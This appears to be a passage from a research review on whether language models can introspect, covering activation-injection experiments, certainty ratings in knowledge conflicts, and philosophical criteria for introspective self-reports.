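| Test set and method | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Original: subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
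| Original: true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Balanced: the model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Balanced: subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Balanced: true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifier did better in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on a simple cue, such as how often each name appears in training text. The models may have used the same cue, in which case they could have succeeded without access to the state they were describing.

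The classifier had some advantages, though. It trained on 450 labelled prompts, while the models saw 30. The 900 prompts appear to be three versions of 300 questions, with the false claim either stated flatly or attributed to a reliable or an unreliable source. Singh and colleagues say they split the prompts at random. If they didn't keep the versions of each question together, about three-quarters of the test prompts had the same names as a training prompt, and a classifier that sees only names could have remembered the label. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues avoided this overlap in their test. Repeating the classifier test with different questions for training and testing would show how accurate it is without the overlap.

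The embeddings also come from the model under test, so they may carry information about what it learned that isn't in the text. A true outside observer would use embeddings from another model, or page views.

These problems make the classifier's exact scores uncertain, but Singh and colleagues don't need to prove that the models relied on names. The original experiment can show privileged access only if it rules out that possibility, and accuracy above chance doesn't rule it out.

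### Is there a reply?

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but the latest version of their paper includes several relevant checks. In one, the labelled examples used different kinds of claim from the test prompts, and accuracy barely fell, from 0.47 to 0.45. So the models weren't relying on the type of claim, but they could still have relied on the names.

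In a more relevant check, Llama and Gemma predicted each other's labels as well as their own. On the 356 of 1,000 cases in which their internal states differed, each model predicted itself better. Demonstrating privileged access requires this kind of comparison, but the choice of cases weakens the evidence. In all 356, one answer clearly dominated in Gemma while neither did in Llama, so a model could do well by predicting its own usual pattern regardless of the question. It would help to include cases with the opposite pattern and to train a names-only classifier separately on each model's labels.

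The researchers also changed the models' internal states without changing the text. When they added activations representing the false answer, Gemma labelled that answer's dominance "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Adding activations for an unrelated name had little effect. Singh and colleagues respond that the model could be estimating the label from its representations of the names, which the added activations altered. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues now accept that ordinary processing of the added content could explain the result, and that only an analysis of the mechanism could show that a separate monitoring process exists.

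Their last experiment tested whether a model uses its internal conflict when it doesn't have to report it. They added activations for both answers to Llama after it had initially given the true answer. This flipped its answer in 10.3% of cases when it was instructed to trust the user, and in 1.4% when it was instructed to trust its own knowledge. They infer that Llama detects the conflict and uses the instructions to resolve it. But an instruction to trust the user may already bring the model closer to switching, so the same added activations would flip its answer more easily.

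Other experiments of this type face the same objection. In earlier work by Ji-An and colleagues, models predicted labels derived from their own internal responses to sentences about right and wrong. Singh and colleagues replaced those labels with ones from a probe trained on shuffled data. The new labels still described the model's internal state but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

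Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control such a state instead of predicting it. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score based on their activations, without being told what it measured. The state usually drifted the same way whether the score rewarded a higher value, a lower one or neither. Some differences were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent.

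### An ambiguous question or a gap in knowledge?

If models judge their certainty mainly from how a question looks, they should recognise a flawed question more easily than a gap in their own knowledge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. A model can answer a question, label it "Data Uncertain" if it is ambiguous or incomplete, or label it "Model Uncertain" if it has an answer that the model can't work out.

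Each kind of uncertainty has an F1 score out of 100, which combines how often the model detects it with how often the label is right. Most of the 18 models tested were better at spotting flawed questions than at recognizing their own limits. On questions requiring knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for flawed questions and 29.0 for its own limits, and Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o (78.2 and 66.6) and Claude Sonnet 4 (74.2 and 67.4).

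Reasoning at length often made models worse at recognising their limits. On mathematics problems, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the standard version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored 0.0 for recognising its own limits, while the standard version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on problems with solutions leads models to expect a solution, so they attribute their failures to the question.

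Even a high score wouldn't show privileged access, because the benchmark counts "Model Uncertain" on an answerable question as both a failure to answer and a correct recognition of that failure. A model could score 100 on both F1 measures by giving that response to every answerable question and "Data Uncertain" to every flawed one. It would only have to tell the two kinds of question apart, not know which ones it could answer. Its accuracy would be zero, so the F1 scores mean little on their own. Many of the answerable questions also look hard, since they come from mathematical olympiads or normally require a web search.

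The distinction matters in a knowledge conflict because a model can say "the sources disagree about who directed this film" or "I don't remember who directed it". Anyone who has seen the sources can check the first statement, but the second is about the model's own memory. UA-Bench contains no conflicting documents, so it doesn't show whether models confuse the two in that situation.

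## Can models tell a change in their internal state from a change in their input?

In the most direct test, four open models could not reliably tell a change in their internal state from a change in their input, though some could tell that something had changed. The test used activation injection, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations without changing the text. This looks like a purer test of introspection than predicting belief dominance, where the names in the prompt were enough to predict the model's state. When the text is the same in every run, an observer who sees only the text can only guess.

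### Injecting a concept

Lindsey used this technique on Anthropic's Claude models. For a concept such as dust, the experiment had five steps:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The vector v that remains represents what is distinctive about dust.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials. Then ask whether it detects one.
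4. While the model processes the question and replies, change the activations h at one layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
5. Ask the same question without an injection, to count false alarms.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could work out the answer from its own text.

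Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 randomly chosen words, at the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found. Opus 4 did about as well. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. Claude usually missed weaker injections, while stronger ones took over its reply. It sometimes denied detecting anything while showing the effect, as when an injection of "ocean" led it to add that the ocean "remains calm".

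The ability also depended on training and the prompt. Base models gave many false alarms and did no better with an injection than without one. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

A second experiment tested whether injecting a concept makes a model hallucinate the word in its input. Lindsey injected a concept such as bread while the model read an unrelated sentence. When asked what word it was thinking about, the model could often name bread or something related, and it could still repeat the sentence exactly when asked to. Every Claude model did both more often than chance, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. However, Lindsey did not ask the model in this experiment where the concept had come from.

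A third experiment is closer to a knowledge conflict. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's previous turn and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that turn, Claude more often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the turn had no similar effect. Claude therefore seems to check an earlier answer against its internal state from before that answer.

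Jeripity Venkata's prior-commitment prompt also inserts an answer into the model's previous turn. If other models make a similar check, they may defend an inserted answer such as "Gus Trikonis" less firmly when they would have answered differently. That would matter most for GPT-4o, because its inserted answers may have come from another model.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspective awareness. The last column applies them to the film example.

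| Criterion | What it requires | "I was never sure about Trikonis" fails if… |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct. | the model remembered Trikonis well. |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description. | the model would say this about any obscure film. |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. | the model inferred its doubt from hedges in its own reasoning. |
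| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words. | the doubt only made hesitant words more likely. |

Injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher sets the state and sees whether the report changes. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having recognised anything about its state.

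This is why Lindsey asks the model in the main experiment whether it detects an injected thought. The model can't answer that question just by following an impulse to say "dust", so it needs a further step. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and acknowledges that none of the experiments identifies a metacognitive representation inside the model.

### Injected thought or manipulated prompt?

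An injected concept doesn't fit the surrounding conversation, so a model could succeed by using a general signal that something is out of place. Lindsey names anomaly detection as one possible mechanism. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi."

In the two-way version, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or done nothing. The three-way version added the option that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. A model that only detected anomalies in general would respond to both kinds of change, while one that could inspect its own state should distinguish injections from prompt changes.

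| Model | Two-way version | Three-way version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Detected injections with few false alarms, but also called manipulated prompts injections | Near chance, with most answers "injection" |
| Gemma 3 27B | Same pattern as Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly answered "nothing" and did not separate the two changes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Detected some injections with few false alarms | Guessed at random when there was a change of either kind |
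| Qwen2.5 72B | Almost never reported a change | Chose either kind of change at most 7.7% of the time and did not separate them |

The instructions could also explain the two-way result for manipulated prompts, because they asked the model to name the concept if it detected an injection. A model that has just read that it must talk about sushi may answer "injection" because that answer lets it talk about sushi. Lindsey checked for a similar problem in Opus 4.1 by inviting it to name a concept of its choice when it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections.

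The three-way version avoids this problem, because both kinds of change call for naming a concept. But a model could identify the manipulation just by reading the prompt. A model that fails to do this may be struggling with the task itself, in which case its failure is weak evidence about its access to internal states. The answers also depended on the wording of the instructions. With a second version, Llama 3.1 70B attributed injections to the prompt about as often as to an injection.

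Singh and colleagues also point out that some prompts may produce nearly the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could tell the two apart. They couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic can change its activations. So their results show that a model can pass the two-way test without being able to say what kind of change it has detected, but not that models lack introspective access.

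Models also misidentify the cause when the change is in their own text. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as 19 open models wrote their replies. Some models often remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted. Others blamed a typo, a joke or the user. After "rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5 72B apologised for its own mistake. Nobody had told these models that tampering was possible, so a typo was a reasonable guess, but the apology still misreported what the model had done.

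### Saying "yes" and finding the place

An injection can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought and compared its logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher. An injection at the first layer reduced that gap by 3.19, which counted as 97.3% accuracy after an adjustment for the model's usual preference.

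They then made the same injections before questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The gap closed by 3.22, slightly more than for the question about injections. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection therefore reflected a general shift towards "yes". That shift was too small to change the typical answer, since "NO" still led by an average of 0.77.

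This explanation fits Claude less well. Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Claude also had to name the right concept, and a shift towards "yes" wouldn't help it do that.

To avoid the problem, Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers.

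A shift towards "yes" can't explain how the model picks one sentence out of ten, but a different bias might. An injection makes a sentence stand out, and the model's attention moved towards it in the next layer. The model might then name that sentence in reply to almost any question. Asking an unrelated question, such as which sentence is the saddest, would test this, but Hahami and colleagues don't report a control of this kind.

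In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters produce such an answer. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or made no change, and the model could name a position or answer "none". Averaged across six kinds of label, the models named the right position in 44 to 66% of injected trials. The 100 test concepts were drawn from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials.

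The model's reports depended largely on two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. "Gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and "router" heads influenced which position it named. The researchers tested these roles by copying gate activity from a run with an injection at one position and router activity from a run with an injection at another. The model named the router's position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3 to 5%.

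Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself count as introspective access, if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into words. They call this introspection in a functional sense and make no claim about awareness. Singh and colleagues would count only a separate process that monitors the model's other computations. The two groups therefore disagree more about how to define introspection than about what the models do.

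Locating a change may also be easy. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, with those of a linear probe. The probe was trained on the model's activations to identify which of nine sentences had been altered.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
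|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was present but the model didn't report it, while by the end it usually reported it. The probe reached 37.2% even before training, when the network's parameters were random. The network's structure alone therefore carries forward a trace of the injection, and a model could learn to read this trace without any broader ability to inspect its own computation. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

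### When only the confidence changes

A model's confidence in its answer may carry information that the answer itself doesn't. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gave eight open models ordinary benchmark questions and altered part of their computation by zeroing, scaling or replacing activations, or adding noise. The models then had to say whether anything had changed and how confident they were in that answer. In matched "sham" runs, the models got the same questions with no alteration.

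No model's yes-or-no answers reliably separated altered runs from sham runs. In the largest set of trials, with 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and a statistical test put it below 0.5015. This precise estimate covers only two of the models. About two-thirds of the pairs came from Qwen2.5-7B, which almost always answered that nothing had changed, so its score had to be close to 0.5. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, including 10 from the smallest model, so it can't rule out modest abilities in some of them.

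Ferrara used linear probes to examine two models and found that both contained information about whether their internal state had been altered. A probe could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B. After training to report such changes, a version of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with alterations it had not seen before. A model can therefore learn to use this information in its reports, but the untrained models didn't use it when they answered yes or no.

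In two models, the confidence attached to an answer predicted whether the answer was right. In all 190 scored runs, Qwen2.5-7B said that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was higher in sham runs (0.86) than in altered runs (0.62). Using that confidence to tell the two kinds of run apart gave an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara concludes that the signal reaches the model's confidence but not its words. A simpler explanation may be that a single estimate produces both the constant answer and the varying confidence. If we read the average ratings as probabilities, the model put the chance of a change at 14% in sham runs and 38% in altered ones. Both are below 50%, so the model would naturally answer "no change" each time, and a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show that its estimate was higher in the altered runs.

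The result for the second model, GLM-4-9B, is much weaker. Its AUROC was 0.587, or 0.571 when Ferrara measured how well confidence separated altered runs from sham runs, with a 95% interval that starts at 0.503. These were the two highest of eight scores, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting them. The paper treats only the Qwen result as established.

Even in Qwen, lower confidence may not be a report about the alteration. Altering a network might lower the confidence it states in anything, just as injections made Llama more likely to say "yes" to anything. In some runs the alteration also continued while the model read the request for a rating, so it could have changed the rating directly. Ferrara compares confidence only between altered and sham runs. Asking the model how confident it is that the Earth is round, with and without the alteration, would help distinguish a report about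 the alteration from a general drop in confidence.

### From injected states to natural certainty

Models may still be able to report their certainty despite these failures. Ordinary training never includes injections, so it doesn't reward models for reporting them. It does include many questions that models can or can't answer, and it may have rewarded them for hedging on the ones they can't. Ferrara also notes that results about imposed changes support only indirect conclusions about ordinary computation.

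The successes don't carry over easily to certainty reports either. A weak memory of who directed *Supercock* is a normal state for a language model, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. A certainty report also has to place that state on a scale, which is different from noticing that one sentence out of ten stands out. The strength comparison by Hahami and colleagues comes closer because the model had to judge degree, but it compared two injections and did not rate either one alone.

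The closest injection evidence on certainty comes from work on Gemma 3 27B, where adding a confidence vector just after an answer raised the model's later confidence rating. This partly meets the grounding criterion. The "yes" problem suggests a further control in which the same vector is injected but the model rates something else, such as the length of its answer. If that rating also rises, the vector may simply raise ratings in general.

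The three-way test has a counterpart in a knowledge conflict, where a model's confidence in "Trikonis" can be low because its memory is weak or because a source has just named David Nutter. Asking the model for the cause isn't enough, since the source is visible and the model could name it without using any information about its internal state. Injection could avoid this problem. In every run, an open model would answer "Trikonis" and then read the same source. In half of the runs, the researcher would also inject low confidence at the end of the model's answer, before the source appears.

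The model would then rate how sure it is now and how sure it was before it read the source. Because the text is identical, only the model's internal state could explain a consistent difference between the two halves. If the second rating were lower in the injected runs, even among runs with the same current certainty, the model would be drawing on a trace of its earlier state. If the second rating only followed the first, the test would show no sign of such a trace.

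## Can behaviour alone show that a model introspects?

Behaviour alone can't show that a model introspects, because a model's report can match its internal state for other reasons. Well-controlled tests can rule out most of those reasons. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that passed such tests would be introspecting, and some argue that only evidence from inside the model could answer that question.

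Suppose a model gives low certainty ratings to films whose directors it barely remembers and high ratings to films it knows well. To conclude that it introspects, we need four claims:

1. The ratings agree with an independent measure of certainty, such as baseline correctness.
2. That measure reflects how firmly the model remembers each director.
3. The strength of the memory causes the rating.
4. It causes the rating in a way that counts as introspection.

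The model's answers can support the first two claims, but they don't show what caused the ratings, or how.

### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They may instead explain a choice using theories about what usually causes such choices. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but only because the theory happens to match it.

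In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair four times as often as the leftmost, explained their choice by the quality of the fabric, and denied that position had mattered. In another experiment, people memorised lists of words that affected their later answers. Outside observers then guessed which lists had affected which answers. The observers' guesses were unrelated to the real effects but closely matched the participants' own explanations, which suggests that the participants were guessing too.

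An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, is closer to a knowledge conflict. People wrote essays against their own opinion, and this changed some people's minds. When those people were asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A model that reads a document naming David Nutter and then says "I was never sure about Trikonis" could be making the same mistake.

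*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study shows that shoppers were wrong about what had caused their decision, but not that they were wrong about the decision process itself. If so, the study is better evidence about acknowledgements than about certainty reports, because a shopper could overlook the effect of position and still know exactly how strong the preference was. But this objection doesn't cover the essay experiment, where people misreported their own earlier opinion.

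### Four other explanations for a match

A model's rating and its decision may share a cause. Training text that often names a film's director strengthens the model's memory of that fact, which helps it resist a contradicting document. The same text may separately teach the model to sound confident about that film. The ratings would then correlate with the strength of the memory without depending on it. Morris and Plunkett, in their post on causal bypassing, quote a similar doubt from researchers who had trained models to have particular attitudes to risk. The models described those attitudes accurately, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had examined themselves or the training had produced the behaviour and the description separately.

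In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin or continue its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. The model then became better at questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although its training included no such questions. Naphade and colleagues present this as an explanation of how models learn to introspect. But the model may only have learned to associate each prompt with a word, and then given that word whether it was asked to answer the prompt or to predict its answer.

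To exclude a shared cause, researchers would have to change the memory itself after training and check whether the rating changes too. In an open model, for example, they could suppress the internal activity that produces the name Trikonis. Morris and Plunkett point out that such tests depend on how precise the intervention is. If the suppression lowered the model's confidence in everything, the rating would fall for that reason and not because the memory had changed. The test therefore requires that the model's confidence in other facts, such as the film's release year, stay the same.

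A model can also infer its state from text it has written. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and judged the setting low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and judged the setting high. Both judgements were right, but anyone who read the sentences could have made them.

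The control for this is an outside observer who sees the same question and text. The observer can be very simple. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model had to predict labels that were derived from the main ways its own activations varied between sentences. A classifier that saw only the initial word representations, before the model had processed them, did about as well. Asking for the rating before the model writes anything removes its own text as a source, but the model can still base the rating on the question.

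The model may also be imitating how people talk about being sure. Lindsey notes that training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate. People often hedge when they discuss obscure old films, so a model that copied them would report low confidence about who directed *Supercock*, however well it remembered the answer.

Imitation can make a model's reports agree with its choices. Before Atkinson and colleagues trained their models to choose for fictional characters, all but the smallest described their choices more accurately than chance. The researchers suggest that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. A model might choose a cheap, quiet washing machine and report that price and noise matter, because most people would do both.

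As a control, they gave each character random preferences, which common sense can't predict. A test of certainty on invented films could do the same by randomly choosing which directors the training text names often. The way people usually talk about famous and obscure films would then give no clue to which directors the model remembered.

Finally, training may have rewarded confidence that sounds appropriate. After learning from large amounts of text, most chatbots go through post-training, which rewards the responses that people or automated graders prefer. If graders like caution on difficult subjects, the model will learn to be cautious there, even about facts it knows.

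Singh and colleagues cite evidence that post-training can shape self-reports. Macar and colleagues added a single learned vector to Gemma 3 27B, which improved its reports of injected concepts by about 75% but left the underlying computation largely unchanged. The model had apparently been detecting more injections than it reported.

Comparing a model's ratings before and after post-training would show how much post-training contributes to them. Researchers could also compare its ratings on questions it can answer with its ratings on questions it can't, using questions that graders would consider equally difficult. If a preference for suitable tone explains the ratings, they should be the same for both groups.

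If the reward depends on whether the model is right, training may teach the model to introspect, because consulting its own memory is the best way to earn the reward. Reward explains the match between stated confidence and accuracy without introspection only if the model can earn that reward from surface features of the question.

Jeripity Venkata's study can't exclude any of the four explanations, because the models rated their confidence after writing their reasoning, and the study had no outside observer and did not alter the models' memories.

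### Is an advantage over outsiders enough?

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass all these controls without introspecting. They accept that introspection requires privileged access, an advantage over outside observers, but do not think this access is sufficient.

They define privileged access using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let t be the text, h(t) the model's hidden states (its activations) as it processes the text, and y(t) a label based on those states, such as "high certainty". A task tests privileged access if

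I(t; y(t)) is low and I(h(t); y(t)) is high.

The label should be hard to predict from the text but easy to predict from the hidden states. No ordinary prompt can literally meet this condition, because in any one model the text determines the hidden states and the hidden states determine the label, so the text is enough to work out the label. The condition makes sense only for an observer who can't run the model. Singh and colleagues seem to mean this, because they describe the relevant information as arising from the interaction between the text and the model's parameters. Activation injection avoids the problem because it changes the hidden states without changing the text.

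They mainly argue that every task a language model performs depends on its hidden states. When a model labels a film review as positive, it computes the label from its internal representation of the review's sentiment, and nobody would call that introspection. If another task asks for a label based on the model's certainty, the model may compute it in the same way, without doing anything unusual. This second task looks introspective to us because we can't see the hidden states.

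Singh and colleagues therefore reserve introspection in the strong sense for second-order processes, which are about another of the model's computations. Recalling who directed *Supercock* is a first-order process because it is about the film, whereas judging how reliable that recall was would be second-order. Answering Nutter would be a first-order error, while correctly answering Trikonis and then rating that answer 1 out of 5 would be a second-order error.

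In people, the two kinds of process can come apart:

- Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one has much better-calibrated confidence.
- Disrupting certain prefrontal regions of the brain can impair confidence judgements without affecting performance.
- Some people are systematically overconfident or underconfident, whatever their accuracy.

Singh and colleagues want similar evidence for language models. A researcher might find a component whose removal spoils the model's ratings but leaves its answers intact. That would not be enough to show introspection, because removing a component that estimates certainty from how obscure a film sounds, without using the model's recall of the director, could have the same effect. The researcher would also need to show that the component receives the recall as an input.

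Singh and colleagues conclude that no purely behavioural test can establish introspection. That is reasonable if the standard is proof, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. But behaviour can still be evidence about mechanisms. They themselves use a behavioural finding, that equally accurate people differ in calibration, to argue that people have a separate second-order process.

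### Self-knowledge without an inner sense

The requirement for a separate process comes from philosophical theories that treat introspection as an inner sense directed at one's own mind. Other theories do not require one. Peter Carruthers argues that people work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's, by interpreting the available evidence. Alex Byrne argues that people answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the world. For example, someone who wants to know whether they believe it will rain considers the weather.

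Both accounts suggest ways for a model to know how sure it is. It could notice that its reasoning wavered between two names and infer that it is unsure, as it might infer about another model. Or it could try to recall who directed *Supercock* and report how much it remembered. Neither requires the ability to inspect hidden states. Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of self-knowledge is possible, but consider it easy to achieve and not what researchers mean when they claim that introspective awareness has emerged in models.

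Comșa and Shanahan's position is close to the inferential theories. They count Gemini's report of its temperature as introspection because the report was accurate and the temperature affected it through the sentence Gemini had written.

They also suggest that a model could report its uncertainty by answering a question several times, out of the user's sight, and measuring how much the answers agree. If it named Trikonis in 11 of 20 attempts, it might say it was only slightly sure. The report would be accurate and would depend on the model's own tendencies.

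*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* replies with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly says they have a fever. Their body temperature caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection. The paper's practical objection is that an outside evaluator could provide everything such a report offers.

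That objection matters less if the only question is whether the report is true. A user who can't run the model 20 times would still benefit from a report based on hidden repeated attempts. The objection matters more for people who want to check a model's reports against something else, or learn about states that its outputs don't reveal.

The table applies three of these standards to results from earlier experiments. Some verdicts come from the papers and others follow from the definitions.

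| Result | Accurate and causally linked | Better than an outside observer | Separate second-order process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini infers its temperature from its own sentence | Yes | No | No |
| A reasoning model solves a problem, then says it can solve it | Yes | No, if others can read the attempt | No |
| Models predict their own behaviour better than trained observers do | Probably | Yes | Not shown |
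| Claude detects and names an injected concept | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Gemma's rating changes when researchers alter its stored confidence | Probably | Not tested | Possible |
| Ratings correlate at 0.134 with baseline correctness | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Gemma's stored confidence is the best candidate for a second-order process, because it seems to contain an assessment of the answer. But in those experiments the answer was already in the prompt, so altering the stored confidence could not have changed it. To show that this process is separate from the one that produces answers, researchers would have to disrupt it while Gemma was still answering and find that the confidence ratings got worse but the answers did not.

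The injection results also depend on how much a report must contain. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept, and that this fits leading theories of introspection in philosophy and psychology. A model might similarly detect that something is wrong with its recall without being able to say how weak its memory is. Jeripity Venkata's five-point scale requires the second judgement, which is harder.

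Naphade and colleagues use a broader definition than any in the table. They say a model introspects if it can accurately compute some property of its own policy (the probability of each output it could produce) without writing out any reasoning. On average, the models they tested predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This is evidence of privileged access, but it does not show whether the models monitored a computation or simply ran part of it early.

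### Looking for a shared mechanism

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside a model for differences between accurate and inaccurate self-reports. Their Qwen3-32B model learned to choose well for fictional characters before it could report its preferences accurately, so they saved checkpoints (copies of the model) from both stages. The correlation between reports and choices was 0.25 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.83 at the later one.

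They then compared the computations behind choices and reports in three steps:

1. Keep both checkpoints fixed, and add an adapter, a small set of new weights, to each.
2. Train both adapters on the same choices by one new character. Repeat this for other characters, and select 32 pairs that choose well but differ clearly in how accurately they report.
3. Estimate how much each part of an adapter contributes to choices and to reports, and measure how similar the two patterns are.

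The average similarity was 0.26 higher in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The researchers could calculate the similarity without reading the reports, so in principle the method could work on reports that nobody knows how to check.

In the accurate reporters, the parts that contributed most to both reports and choices were in layer 38 of the model's 64. In the inaccurate reporters, the parts that contributed most to reports were also in layer 38, but those that contributed most to choices were in layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the inaccurate reporters stored the preferences too late in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them.

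Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers kept only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. In the second, the researchers let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that chose well but normally reported badly. Its reports became much more accurate. The second experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers decided where the model could store the preferences.

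The design also addresses several of the other explanations for a match. The preferences the model had to report were random, it couldn't see its earlier choices, and its new training didn't reward suitable-sounding reports.

Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared cause as evidence *for* a grounded report, but whether it is depends on whether the cause lies in training or in the model. If training separately teaches a model to choose a quiet washing machine and to say that noise matters, the report doesn't depend on any preference in the model. If the model stores one preference and uses it for both tasks, changing that preference would change both the choice and the report, so the report would be grounded in the preference.

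The report might still not be grounded in the decision. The prompt asks the model how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but also tells it not to report a decision. The model makes its choices only in other conversations, so it could answer by looking up the stored preference without monitoring any act of choosing. Singh and colleagues could describe the choice and the report as two first-order uses of the same information, but under Comșa and Shanahan's definition the report would be introspective.

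The same applies to certainty. Suppose a faint memory of Trikonis makes a model follow the document and give a low certainty rating. The rating is introspectively faithful because it matches and depends on the certainty that drove the choice, even if the model did not observe itself deciding.

The study's limits make its method hard to apply to ordinary certainty reports for now. The researchers created the preferences through training, so they knew the five numbers that made up each one and the simple sum that combined them. Nobody has comparable information about what a commercial model learned about films. The main results also come from adapters in one family of models. A 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 also reported its preferences accurately and stored them in early layers, but it never went through a stage of choosing well while reporting badly.

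The method distinguishes groups better than individual models. Similarity varied widely among the accurate reporters (standard deviation 0.26), so a low score is weak evidence against a model's reports. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters were built on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier checkpoint. The additional training, rather than accurate reporting, could therefore explain part of the difference in similarity.

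A version for knowledge conflicts could use an open model trained on invented films. Researchers would estimate which components make the model resist a document that names the wrong director, and which determine its certainty rating. Some components would overlap simply because both tasks involve processing the same film title, so researchers could measure this baseline by asking for something unrelated to the model's certainty, such as the film's genre. If the components behind resistance overlapped much more with those behind the certainty rating than with those behind the genre answer, the model would probably be using the same memory to resist the document and to report its certainty.
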